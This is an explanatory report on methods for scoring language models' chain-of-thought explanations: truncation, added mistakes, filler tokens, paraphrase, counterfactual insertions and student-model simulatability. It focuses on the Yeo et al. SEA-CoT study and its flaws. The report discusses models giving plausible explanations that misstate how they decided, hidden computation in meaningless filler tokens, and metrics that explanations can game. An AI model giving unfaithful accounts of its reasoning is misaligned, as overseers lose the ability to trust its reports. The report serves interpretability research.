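# Scoring Prompted Explanations from Language Models on Faithfulness, Robustness and Utility

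## What a prompted explanation is and what it can be scored on

A prompted explanation is text that a language model is prompted to write and that purports to give the reasons for the model's answer. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. The best-known prompted explanation is the chain of thought, or CoT, which is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer, often after just an instruction to think step by step. Chains of thought raise accuracy on many tasks, and people also read them as explanations when deciding whether to rely on an answer, for instance in fact-checking. Newer models trained to reason write a long chain of thought, which researchers call a reasoning trace, without any such prompt.

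Researchers have scored explanations to test how far that reading is justified. They score faithfulness (whether the text reflects how the model reached the answer), robustness (whether the answer stays the same after harmless rewording) and utility (whether the text helps anyone).

### Before the answer and after it

Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, published OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 multiple-choice questions in elementary science. One of them asks: "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?" The options are (A) a new pair of jeans, (B) a steel spoon, (C) cotton candy and (D) a cotton hat. Getting it right takes a science fact, that metal conducts heat, and the common knowledge that steel is a metal. A model could respond in any of these ways:

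- A bare answer: "B."
- A chain of thought and then the answer: "Heat passes easily through thermal conductors. Metals are thermal conductors. A steel spoon is metal, and the other three things are not. So the answer is B."
- The answer and then an explanation: "B. Steel is a metal, and metals conduct heat well."

Only the chain of thought can have affected the choice of B, because its sentences about conductors are part of the text from which the model computes the answer letter. When the explanation follows the answer, the model writes B before it mentions steel, and nothing it writes afterwards can change that letter.

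Reasoning can precede an answer without causing it, as Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model's computation may already favour B by the end of the question, in which case the four sentences of reasoning make no difference. An explanation that comes after the answer can still be true, since the remark about steel may accurately describe what led to B. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. "Explanatory" faithfulness is about whether the text reflects how the model decides. Researchers can test it on explanations that come before or after the answer, for example by inserting a word into the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it when the answer changes. "Causal" faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the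 text, so the text has to come first.

### Criteria that come apart

The usual definitions of faithfulness and plausibility come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, who may find a false account just as convincing as a true one.

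Utility is how much an explanation helps its recipient do a task. For human recipients, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives more accurate or better calibrated decisions as example goals. The recipient can also be a student model, a smaller model that researchers train with another model's explanations. Robustness is whether the answer stays the same under changes that should not matter, so it is necessary to specify what changed. In this report, it is usually the wording of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe another use of the term, in which researchers make a small change to the input and check whether the *explanation* remains stable.

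An explanation can have one of these properties and lack the rest. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model's explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which reassures the physician, but the prediction depends on the number of days since the last visit or the weekday of the appointment. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and arguably worse than no explanation, because the physician stops checking.

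In their opposite case, a student asks a model for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have retrieved 120 from memory, or computed it in a way no human would recognise. A true account of that process could be too tangled to follow, and even a clear one would not teach the student to multiply the numbers.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a contrived example of explanations that are useful but not faithful. Their fictional system explains each decision by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations and so perform better at their task. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided, so better human performance is no evidence of faithfulness.

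Robustness is the easiest of the three properties to achieve on its own. Suppose a model picks option B whatever the question, and explains one such choice with "spoons are shiny". The model still picks B however that explanation is reworded, so the explanation counts as robust, even though it is a false account of the choice and helps nobody.

### Why faithfulness takes an experiment

A reader who knows a little physics can check that the reasoning about the spoon is correct, but the model may not have used that reasoning to choose its answer. The spoon is also the odd one out, as the only hard object in a list with denim, cotton and spun sugar. Mihaylov and colleagues tested how well simple programs could do using such giveaways. One ignored the question text, and another looked for the odd one out. These baselines reached up to 48% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A language model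 could pick B by the same shortcut and then write the same four sentences, word for word, as a model that had worked from conductivity, so a reader could not tell the two apart from the text.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model's process would not need the explanation. An answer key written by people does not help either, because it reflects how the model ought to reason. They also argue against yes-or-no verdicts. An explanation simplifies, so someone will always find an input where it departs from the real process. A score is more useful because it can show how faithful a kind of explanation is, and on which tasks.

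Researchers therefore make a deliberate edit, called a perturbation, to the question or the explanation and see whether the answer changes. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it does.

Researchers disagree about how much these tests reveal. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the tests measure only self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's outputs. They regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because quite different internal processes could produce an answer and an explanation that agree. Siegel and colleagues reply that when an edit changes the answer, it shows that the real process depends on the thing edited. Both points seem right, and they are compatible. A changed answer shows a dependence at one point and for one question, but not whether the explanation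 describes the rest of the process. An unchanged answer shows even less, because the model may have had a second route to the same answer.

### Four edits to a chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues devised four edits to a model's chain of thought, each a test for a particular way the reasoning could mislead. Later studies have borrowed these edits. Lanham and colleagues worked mostly with one 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, including OpenBookQA, and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. They put the edited reasoning back into the prompt and asked for the most likely answer.

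The simplest test is to cut the reasoning short. The researchers removed all of it, then all but the first sentence, then all but the first two, and asked for an answer each time. If the reasoning about the spoon leads the model to B, stopping after "Heat passes easily through thermal conductors" should often produce a different answer. If the model still answers B at every cut, the reasoning looks post-hoc, meaning that the model produced it when its answer was already settled.

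Adding a mistake tests for the same fault. A language model introduces an error into one sentence, changing "Metals are thermal conductors" to, say, "Metals block heat", and the original model continues the reasoning from there. If the model relies on that reasoning, it should no longer choose B, the spoon. But since it writes the remaining steps afresh, it may openly correct the error and return to B. The test then counts the reasoning as ignored, even though the model used it to reach the answer.

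For both edits, Lanham and colleagues measured the share of answers that matched those from the intact reasoning. They plotted that share against the fraction of the reasoning left before the cut or the mistake, and used the area above the curve as the score. The score is zero if the answer never changes, and higher scores suggest greater faithfulness. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model scored 0.44 for cuts and 0.52 for mistakes. On OpenBookQA, it scored 0.07 and 0.15.

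Parcalabescu and Frank object that the tests assume a model needs its reasoning to get the answer. On OpenBookQA it mostly did not, since it answered 82% of the questions correctly without reasoning and 84% with it. A low score on the spoon question may therefore only mean that the question was easy. Other results from Lanham and colleagues support this reading. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one did, and when they varied the difficulty of addition problems, answers to the easier ones depended less on the written steps. But answers can depend on reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning added only about one point of accuracy, yet the score for cuts was 0.26, the second highest.

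Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots tests a different possibility, that a chain of thought helps only because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. If the content matters, replacing it with dots should remove any accuracy the reasoning had gained. In 2023 tests, accuracy with dots was no better than with an immediate answer, and on OpenBookQA it fell slightly as the string grew.

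That result has not held for newer models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler between question and answer raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, from 54% to about 72% on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. They also recovered the intermediate values from the model's internal states at the filler positions. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, report gains of up to 13 percentage points across 13 frontier models, though not for every model, task or type of filler. At least on short synthetic problems, then, a model can do useful computation at tokens that carry no meaning for a reader, and the filler test can now detect it.

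Paraphrasing tests whether a model's punctuation or choice of words might carry information that helps it answer but that no human reader would notice. A language model that has not seen the question rewords the opening of the reasoning, and the original model continues from the new version. Rewording the whole chain would show little, because its last steps nearly always state the answer. If the wording carries no hidden information, replacing "Metals are thermal conductors" with "Metals let heat through" should not change the answer. Accuracy after paraphrasing stayed close to the original on almost every task, and Lanham and colleagues concluded that particular phrasings were unlikely to explain the benefit of the reasoning. They meant this as a check on faithfulness, but it fits the definition of robustness just as well.

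What counts as a good result depends on the edit. Cuts, mistakes and filler all damage the content of the reasoning, so the answer should change if it depends on that content, and a change counts as a good result. Paraphrasing preserves the content, so the answer should stay the same. Parcalabescu and Frank ran each edit as a pass-or-fail test on 11 open models, including GPT-2, a weak model from 2019 with accuracy close to chance. On 100 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-2 passed 0% of the tests with cuts, mistakes and filler and 100% of those with paraphrases, because its answers did not respond to the edits. A model whose answer changed after any edit, however small, would get the opposite scores. Someone who ran only one of the tests could mistake either model for an excellent one.

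This is a good reason to score several things at once, but before 2024 researchers mostly did not. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, noted that earlier evaluations of chains of thought had looked only at faithfulness, and that Lanham and colleagues had examined a single prompting technique. A single criterion also serves some users badly. In the examples from Agarwal and colleagues, the physician needs a true account and the student needs one that teaches, and a prompting method that improves the second might well worsen the first. Only a comparison on several criteria would reveal that. Such a comparison would not settle how much each criterion should count. Lanham and colleagues had already faced a similar problem within faithfulness, because they could not tell how much weight each of their tests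 deserved without knowing the model's real process.

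## How five prompting methods were scored in 2024

Yeo and colleagues had one language model answer the same questions under five prompting methods, then scored each method's explanations on four tests: one for robustness, two for faithfulness and one for utility. Because the model and the questions stayed the same, differences in scores should reflect the prompting method, but in places the tests treat the methods differently, which could also affect the scores.

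### The model and the questions

Yeo and colleagues used Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They ran it in 4-bit form because a less compressed version would have left too little memory on their four graphics cards for generating text. The study's public code, *wj210/CoT_interpretability* on GitHub, uses the version tuned for chat.

The questions came from three datasets. OpenBookQA, the source of the spoon question, has four options per question. QASC has eight, and its questions require the model to combine several facts. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that do not state the steps needed to answer them.

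In a preliminary experiment, Yeo and colleagues compared a single model that wrote both the explanation and the answer with a pair of models, one explaining and the other answering. They replaced each explanation with one from a different question and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell further for the single model, whose explanations also scored higher on utility. The main study therefore had Llama-2 explain its own answers.

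### Five ways to get an explanation

Plain chain of thought uses one pass. For OpenBookQA, the prompt shows seven solved questions, each with a sentence or two of reasoning. The model then writes reasoning and an answer for a new question, choosing the most probable token at every step.

Self-consistency samples ten chains of thought and takes a majority vote on the answer. To make the chains differ, the model draws each token at random from the 50 most likely. If six of the ten chains end in B, the answer is B, and any of those six could serve as the explanation. Yeo and colleagues used the one the model had given the highest overall probability. Any such explanation is incomplete because it doesn't describe the vote that decided the answer.

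With question decomposition, the model breaks the problem into smaller questions, answers them and combines the results. For the spoon question, it might ask what kind of material lets heat through, answer "metal", and then ask which option is made of metal. The smaller questions and their answers count as the explanation.

In Self-Refine, the model makes a first attempt, rates its explanation from 1 to 5 for each of factuality, relevance and informativeness, and then writes a new version. It repeats this until it judges the result good enough or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In one worked example in the prompt, the question is what happens when someone stands miles away from Mount Rushmore. The explanation scores 5 out of 15, then 8, then 15, and the answer changes from (a) to (c) to (d). None of the ratings measures faithfulness, so an explanation could earn all 15 points for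 its facts about the subject and still misdescribe how the model chose its answer.

Yeo and colleagues developed the fifth method, Self-Entailment-Alignment Chain-of-Thought (SEA-CoT). Like self-consistency, it samples ten chains and takes a vote, but it uses a different rule to choose which of the winning chains to present.

### How SEA-CoT chooses

SEA-CoT gives each candidate explanation a score and picks the highest:

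score = entailment probability + word overlap

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. To get the entailment probability, the researchers show Llama-2 seven example pairs of sentences, each labeled "yes" or "no", then have it label the explanation paired with the question and answer. If the model outputs "yes", they use the probability of "yes", and if it outputs "no", they use one minus the probability of "no".

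Word overlap is the number of distinct words that the explanation shares with the question and answer, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. The count leaves out stopwords, common words such as "the" and "of".

Suppose two of the chains that voted for the steel spoon read as follows:

- Candidate 1: "A steel spoon is metal, and heat can travel through metal."
- Candidate 2: "The spoon is metal, which conducts heat far better than cotton or denim."

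Removing stopwords from the question and answer leaves five words: *let*, *heat*, *travel*, *steel* and *spoon*. Candidate 1 also has five (*steel*, *spoon*, *metal*, *heat*, *travel*). The two texts share four of their six distinct words, so the overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Candidate 2 has eight words and shares only *spoon* and *heat*, so its overlap is 2/11, or 0.18. If the model gives entailment probabilities of 0.80 and 0.95, the totals are 1.47 and 1.13, so SEA-CoT presents candidate 1.

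Candidate 2 loses because its extra words lower the overlap, even though it has the higher entailment probability and explains why the other options are worse. The formula gives higher scores to explanations that stay close to the wording of the question and answer. Neither term measures how the model reached the answer, so any improvement in faithfulness from SEA-CoT would be indirect.

The entailment prompt is also inconsistent. Its question is whether the hypothesis entails the premise, but its example verdicts follow the usual direction, from premise to hypothesis. In one example, the premise that a man is playing an electric guitar on stage entails the hypothesis that a man is playing guitar on stage. It is therefore somewhat uncertain which direction the model judged.

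If only one chain supports the winning answer, SEA-CoT has nothing to rank and falls back on self-consistency. This should happen only when some samples contain no usable answer, because with ten samples and at most eight options, at least two chains would otherwise agree.

### Rewording the explanation and adding a mistake

The table sets out the four tests.

| Test | Criterion | What the researchers change | What they measure | Better |
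|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Robustness | The wording of the explanation | Flip rate | Low |
| Added mistake | Faithfulness | A fact in the explanation | Flip rate | High |
| Counterfactual question | Faithfulness | The question | Share of new explanations that do not mention the change | Low |
| Simulatability | Utility to a student model | Whether the student sees the explanation | Gain in the student's accuracy, adjusted | High |

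The paraphrase and mistake tests adapt two of the edits that Lanham and colleagues devised. In the original tests, the model continued its reasoning after the edit. Here, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrites the explanation and Llama-2 only answers again, so Llama-2 cannot correct a mistake in later steps.

The change also makes it easier for a model to keep its answer when the explanation is paraphrased, because the explanation often names the chosen option. One example in the appendix asks which option best demonstrates "force causing an increase in speed", and the explanation is that a full bag swung in circles does. GPT-3.5's paraphrase still mentions a bag that "rotates in circular motion", so a model could match it to the right option without following the reasoning.

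The mistakes vary a great deal in strength. In the bag example, GPT-3.5 changed "increase" to "decrease" but kept the bag in the explanation. In another example, the correct option is that the sun is responsible for "plants sprouting, blooming and wilting", and the original explanation ends with nearly the same words. In the version with a mistake, the plant needs money to grow, and the closing words are gone. The model could change its answer there because the explanation no longer includes the option, so a changed answer would be weak evidence that the model relied on the false claim.

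Question decomposition explanations are edited less than those from other methods. GPT-3.5 edits only one question-and-answer pair, and when adding a mistake, it changes only the answer in that pair. The rest of the explanation stays intact and may be enough to support the original choice. This should help question decomposition on the paraphrase test and hurt it on the mistake test, regardless of the method's actual quality.

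A more serious problem is that Yeo and colleagues filtered the edits by their effect, keeping a paraphrase only if the answer stayed the same and a mistake only if the answer changed. If "the answer" means Llama-2's answer, this filter guarantees a flip rate of 0% for paraphrases and 100% for mistakes. The published rates are neither, so the filter must have worked in some other way.

In their limitations section, Yeo and colleagues write that they asked "the modifier" to check the outcome. The modifier was GPT-3.5, so most likely GPT-3.5 judged whether each edit would change the answer, and the researchers then tried the remaining edits on Llama-2. The paper doesn't confirm this, and its appendix includes the prompts for writing the edits but none for checking them. The researchers also don't report how many edits failed, or whether they rewrote the failed edits or dropped those questions.

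On that reading, the filter usefully removes paraphrases that accidentally changed the meaning. It probably also removes sound paraphrases that would have changed Llama-2's answer, and mild mistakes that would not have changed it. Compared with unfiltered edits, the flip rates would then be too low for paraphrases and too high for mistakes. The filter may also make the methods harder to compare. GPT-3.5 edited each method's explanations separately, as wj210 specifies, so if the researchers dropped failures, each method was scored on a slightly different set of questions.

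### Changing the question

The remaining faithfulness test comes from Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They insert a word or short phrase into the input and, if the model's answer changes, look for the insertion in the new explanation.

One of their examples uses e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes a man in a black suit, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral". When the researchers change "suit" to "blue suit", it answers "contradiction" and explains that "A man is not a tall person." This explanation counts as unfaithful because it omits the word "blue", which changed the model's answer.

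Atanasova and colleagues inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or words chosen by a small model they had trained to find insertions that change the answer. For one model on e-SNLI, random insertions changed 39% of the answers. The explanation left out the inserted word in 60% of those cases, or 23% of the whole test set. These are very different figures for the same result, and Sun, who used the test in 2026, reports both.

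Atanasova and colleagues insert a word and check whether the answer changes, but the new answer may well be wrong. Yeo and colleagues changed this test by having GPT-4 pick the second most likely option and alter the question so that this option becomes correct. For example, the answer to "Which of these things will supplement a squirrel's caloric needs?" is nuts. GPT-4 replaces the squirrel with a bear, and the answer becomes fish. The researchers used GPT-4 for this step because GPT-3.5 often wrote nonsensical questions that none of the options could answer. GPT-3.5 then picks out the changed words.

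The test calls an explanation unfaithful under three conditions:

1. The altered question contains a change and has a new correct answer.
2. The model answers both the original and the altered question correctly.
3. The new explanation has no overlap with the change.

The first two conditions determine which questions count, and the third determines whether the explanation passes. For example, if Llama-2 answers "nuts" and then "fish", explaining the second answer with "fish are rich in fat" is unfaithful, but "a bear eats fish" passes.

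Because of the second condition, the test covers only correct answers. It cannot detect when a model gives a plausible reason for a wrong answer it reached through a shortcut, and readers particularly need a faithful explanation in such cases. The test will also score methods with different accuracy on different sets of questions.

The third condition is lenient. In the example about force, GPT-4 changes the question to ask about friction, and GPT-3.5 marks the change as "friction causing a decrease in speed", although "speed" was already in the original question. If any shared word counts as overlap, an explanation that mentions speed but ignores friction will pass. For question decomposition, however, the researchers looked only at the answers to the smaller questions, so a mention of the bear in one of the questions themselves, where it would most naturally appear, would not count.

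SEA-CoT has an advantage on this test because it selects explanations for their overlap with the question, and an explanation passes if it overlaps with the altered part of the question. SEA-CoT could therefore score well by repeating the question, even if its explanations don't describe the model's reasons any better.

The test may also be too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection to a related test, in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Any explanation simplifies, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. Atanasova and colleagues concede much the same about their own test, and add that a model could get a perfect score on it and still write unfaithful explanations.

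This excuses some omissions more than others. "Fish are rich in fat" is a reasonable short answer even though it doesn't name the bear. An example in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) is harder to defend. A model had to judge whether "An older man is outdoors" follows from a description of a man sweeping the ground near a building. It answered "neutral" with 99.8% confidence. When the researchers made the building "grayish", the model answered with 93.8% confidence that the sentence did follow, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The man was also sweeping in the original description, so the stated reason cannot account for the change.

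Researchers can also avoid relying on mentions. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), the model explains why it rejected a candidate by naming what was missing. The experimenter then adds the missing content and asks again. If the stated reason was real, the model's choice should change. Control edits of the same length help show whether the choice changed because of the added content or just the extra text.

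### Explanations that mention everything

A model can pass the counterfactual test without revealing anything about its reasons. As Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024, an explanation that repeats the whole input will always contain the inserted word, so its unfaithfulness score is 0%. They argue that an informative explanation must mention influential words more often than words that had no influence.

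They also object to treating the effect of an edit as all or nothing. With two options, the original test counts an edit that moves the probability of one option from 49% to 51%, because the answer changes. It doesn't count an edit that moves the probability from 1% to 49%, because the answer stays the same, even though the shift is 24 times as large.

Their replacement, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, measures how much each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities (half the sum of the absolute changes across all the options) and records whether the explanation mentions that word. The score is the correlation between the two, from -1 to 1, where 0 means that whether a word is mentioned is unrelated to how much it mattered. An explanation can no longer score well by repeating the whole input, because it would mention unimportant words as often as important ones.

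The two tests can disagree about which explanations are more faithful. Siegel and colleagues tried both on Llama-2 70B, which answered first and then explained. The original test rated explanations on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five options, as more faithful than those on e-SNLI, finding 24% unfaithful compared with 29%. The other test reversed the ranking, with correlations of 0.08 for ECQA and 0.41 for e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

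Those explanations were probably long partly because the prompt contained long explanations written by people. Yeo and colleagues' methods also differ in the examples given to the model and the form of explanation requested. Some of the differences in their counterfactual scores could come simply from how much of the question each method repeats.

In the 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and formalized the objection. They call a score gameable if a model can do well on it when mentions and effects are statistically unrelated. They proved that in this situation a model can still get a perfect score on the original test, but its correlation score cannot rise above zero.

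They also found that the probabilities matter less than the title of their 2024 paper suggests. A simpler version of the test records only whether the answer changed and correlates that with whether the explanation mentions the word. This version accounted for 92% of the variance in the full version's scores, while the original test accounted for 9%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from including insertions that did not change the answer. Yeo and colleagues' first two conditions exclude those cases, so their scores cannot distinguish an informative explanation from one that repeats everything.

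Correlation has a bias of its own, towards short explanations. Let *h* be the share of important words that the explanations mention, *f* the share of unimportant words that they mention, and *k* the number of important words for each unimportant one. The simpler version of the score is then

√k × (h − f) / √[(hk + f) × ((1 − h)k + 1 − f)]

Suppose that a model's concise explanations mention 40% of the important words and 5% of the unimportant ones, while its detailed explanations mention 90% and 40%. If important and unimportant words are equally common, the detailed explanations score higher, by 0.52 to 0.42. If there is only one important word for every hundred unimportant ones, the concise explanations score higher, by 0.15 to 0.10. Only the mix of inserted words differs between the two cases. The second case is the realistic one, because random insertions rarely change an answer. On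 one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from Alibaba.

To remove this bias, Siegel and colleagues ask a model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plot *h* against *f* for each length and measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means mentions are uninformative, and 1 is perfect. The two styles in the example give an area of 0.81 no matter how rare the important words are. This score doesn't require probabilities, so researchers can use it on models whose developers don't disclose them.

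A model trained on even the improved scores might learn to fill its explanations with adjectives and adverbs, because the tests insert only those kinds of words. The researchers used ordinary common-sense tasks, which give a model little incentive to hide how it decided. They found that larger and more accurate models were more faithful, but this may not hold when people would object to the true reason for a model's answer.

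### What a student model gains

For the utility test, the researchers trained a student model, T5-base (220 million parameters), on questions together with Llama-2's explanations. This was the only one of the four tests that required explanations for the training questions as well as the test questions.

The score is leakage-adjusted simulatability, from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* by Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020). It is based on the idea that a good explanation should help an observer predict a model's answer. The observer's accuracy is a poor measure of this because the observer may be able to predict the answer from the question alone, or the explanation may give the answer away.

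Hase and colleagues account for easy questions by subtracting the observer's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with the explanation. They also check for explanations that give away the answer by showing the observer the explanation without the question. An explanation is classified as leaking if the observer still predicts the answer. They calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then average the two gains with equal weight, regardless of group size.

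Suppose there are 100 questions, and 80 of the explanations leak. On those 80, the student gets 48 right without the explanations and 76 with them. On the other 20, it gets 10 right without them and 11 with them.

- Gain on leaking explanations: (76 − 48) / 80 = 0.35
- Gain on non-leaking explanations: (11 − 10) / 20 = 0.05
- Adjusted score: (0.35 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20

The plain gain is 29 extra correct answers out of 100, or 0.29. The adjusted score is lower because nearly all of the gain came from explanations that gave the answer away. A score can also be negative if the explanations mislead the student. One method that Hase and colleagues tested scored about -16 percentage points on sentence pairs.

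Leaking does not make an explanation bad. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and 97% of the time on e-SNLI. But when almost all explanations leak, half of the score depends on very few questions. In the example, each non-leaking question counts four times as much as a leaking one. If 97 of the 100 explanations leaked, one more correct answer among the remaining three would raise the score by 0.17. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that heavy leakage may make the averaging ineffective. *RORA* (2024) proposes a measure designed to resist leakage and reports that it agrees better with human evaluation.

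The adjustment is less reliable on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, than on QASC, which has eight options per question. On a yes-or-no question, a student that sees only a useless explanation will still guess right about half the time, and the test will then classify the explanation as leaking. Lucky guesses are much rarer with eight options.

Yeo and colleagues also seem to have changed what the student predicts. In the original, the student predicts the model's own answer, right or wrong. Yeo and colleagues write that the student predicts "the task label" and describe the score as an increase in task performance, which suggests that the target is the correct answer. *REV* (2022), which proposes another measure of explanations, treats scoring against the correct answer as a separate metric called rationale quality.

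The difference matters when the model is wrong. Suppose Llama-2 chooses cotton candy for the heat question and explains that sugar conducts heat well. If a student reads this and also picks cotton candy, it has matched Llama-2's answer, so the original score rewards the explanation. If the target is the correct answer instead, the same explanation lowers the score. With that target, utility depends partly on how often each prompting method gets the answer right.

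Yeo and colleagues justify the measure by writing that it "highly correlates with human judgment". The evidence from Hase and colleagues is weaker. Three of them took the observer's place for 600 examples, and their example-by-example scores correlated with the model's at 0.29, which they call moderate. They also collected 902 quality ratings from crowd workers, which did not track the adjusted score well. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave the answer away.

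## What the five methods scored and how the average depends on its weights

SEA-CoT had the highest average score of the five methods. Yeo and colleagues report that it beat most of the others by more than 75% on OpenBookQA. They describe self-consistency as competitive but still well behind. Self-Refine did worse than they expected, which they attribute to the difficulty of writing example prompts that lead a model to keep improving on its earlier attempts. Far more capable models replaced Llama-2 long ago, but the scores are still a useful example of how much a ranking can depend on the way researchers combine their tests.

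SEA-CoT's lead did not hold on every test. In one test, GPT-3.5 added a mistake to the explanation, and a changed answer counted as a good result. SEA-CoT did poorly on this test, while Self-Refine did well.

### Why a less accurate method can look more faithful

Yeo and colleagues attribute this result to differences in accuracy. SEA-CoT answered the most questions correctly, while Self-Refine did poorly, and they think this made Self-Refine more likely to change its answer. A model that has learned that steel conducts heat can still choose the spoon when given the statement "Metals block heat". A less certain model may change its answer to match the statement, which earns it a better score even if its original explanation was no more truthful.

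Independent evidence for this comes from the same family of models. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) studied a simpler measure from Lanham and colleagues, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. A high share counts as unfaithful because the reasoning seems to have made no difference. Lanham and colleagues had found that this share closely predicts the results of cutting the reasoning short and of adding mistakes to it.

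Some weak models favour a particular letter whatever the question is. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning by the share on which it keeps the same letter after the options are shuffled. If both shares are 90% for a weak model, its corrected score is 1. A strong model might give the same answer with and without reasoning 80% of the time but keep its letter only 25% of the time after shuffling, because the right answer has moved. Its corrected score is 3.2, so it now looks much less faithful than the weak model.

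Across Llama 2 and two other model families, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected one. Bentham and colleagues therefore doubted that the measure captures faithfulness. They suggested that larger models may already contain the knowledge that their chains of thought spell out. Parcalabescu and Frank raise a similar objection, that a model may not need its reasoning. The same doubt applies whenever researchers use added mistakes to compare prompting methods that differ in accuracy.

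### Choosing from the same ten chains

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the mistake scores also varied when accuracy should have been constant. On StrategyQA, Yeo and colleagues compared five rules for choosing which of the ten sampled chains to present. One rule, self-consistency as they used it in the main study, takes the most probable chain. Another, SEA-CoT, combines overlap with entailment. All figures are percentages except utility, which is in percentage points.

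| Selection rule | Paraphrase flip rate (low is better) | Counterfactual unfaithfulness (low is better) | Mistake flip rate (high is better) | Utility to the student model (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.1 | 6.44 | 62.17 | 11.87 |
| Most probable | 1.8 | 6.6 | 61.8 | 12.59 |
| Overlap only | 1.56 | 5.04 | 70.83 | 14.88 |
| Entailment only | 2.38 | 5.46 | 69.99 | 13.46 |
| Overlap and entailment (SEA-CoT) | 1.2 | 3.81 | 61.24 | 16.97 |

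All five rules pick from the chains that voted for the winning answer, so they explain the same answers. Even so, the mistake flip rate ranges from 61% to 71%.

Because the rules shared the same answers, none could raise its utility score by getting more questions right, which makes the utility column easier to trust. SEA-CoT's explanations scored 5 points higher there than randomly chosen ones, even though the student was a separate model and neither term in SEA-CoT's formula measures what a student learns. This is probably the study's best evidence that SEA-CoT does something worthwhile.

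The mistake column is harder to understand. Overlap alone scored 70.83 and entailment alone 69.99, but the two together scored 61.24. The combined rule must often choose the same chain as one of its parts, so a result almost nine points below the lower of their scores is odd. SEA-CoT's higher accuracy cannot account for the gap, because all three rules choose explanations for the same answers. Yeo and colleagues do not discuss the gap.

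### Smaller models and more samples

Yeo and colleagues also varied the size of the model and the number of chains it sampled, again using SEA-CoT on StrategyQA.

| Model | Chains sampled | Paraphrase flip rate | Counterfactual unfaithfulness | Mistake flip rate | Utility to the student model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 10 | 1.2 | 3.81 | 61.24 | 16.97 |
| 13B | 10 | 4.1 | 4.38 | 69.62 | 6.16 |
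| 7B | 10 | 3.79 | 7.81 | 70.62 | 15.97 |
| 70B | 30 | 2.01 | 5.98 | 67.77 | 17.2 |
| 70B | 50 | 1.8 | 6.49 | 68.40 | 18.7 |

The largest model did best on every test except added mistakes, where the smaller models changed their answers more often. This is consistent with the explanation based on accuracy. Utility scores didn't rise steadily with model size, since the 13B model's explanations helped the student far less than the 7B model's. Yeo and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

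They also conclude that, with SEA-CoT, even the 7B model can produce more interpretable explanations than the 70B model does with the other methods. The tables allow this to be checked for one of those methods, self-consistency. The 7B model did better on added mistakes (70.62 against 61.8) and utility (15.97 against 12.59), but worse on paraphrases (3.79 against 1.8) and counterfactual questions (7.81 against 6.6). Which model is "more interpretable" therefore depends on how much weight each test is given.

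Siegel and colleagues found a link between size and faithfulness within each family of models. *Lie to Me* (2026) later compared 12 reasoning models from different families, with a Claude Sonnet model as judge, and found almost no linear relationship between size and faithfulness (R² = 0.07). QwQ-32B scored 56.3% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0%, although both have 32 billion parameters. The two studies' findings are compatible if differences in training between families matter more than size. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also reports that higher accuracy does not necessarily go with more faithful reasoning.

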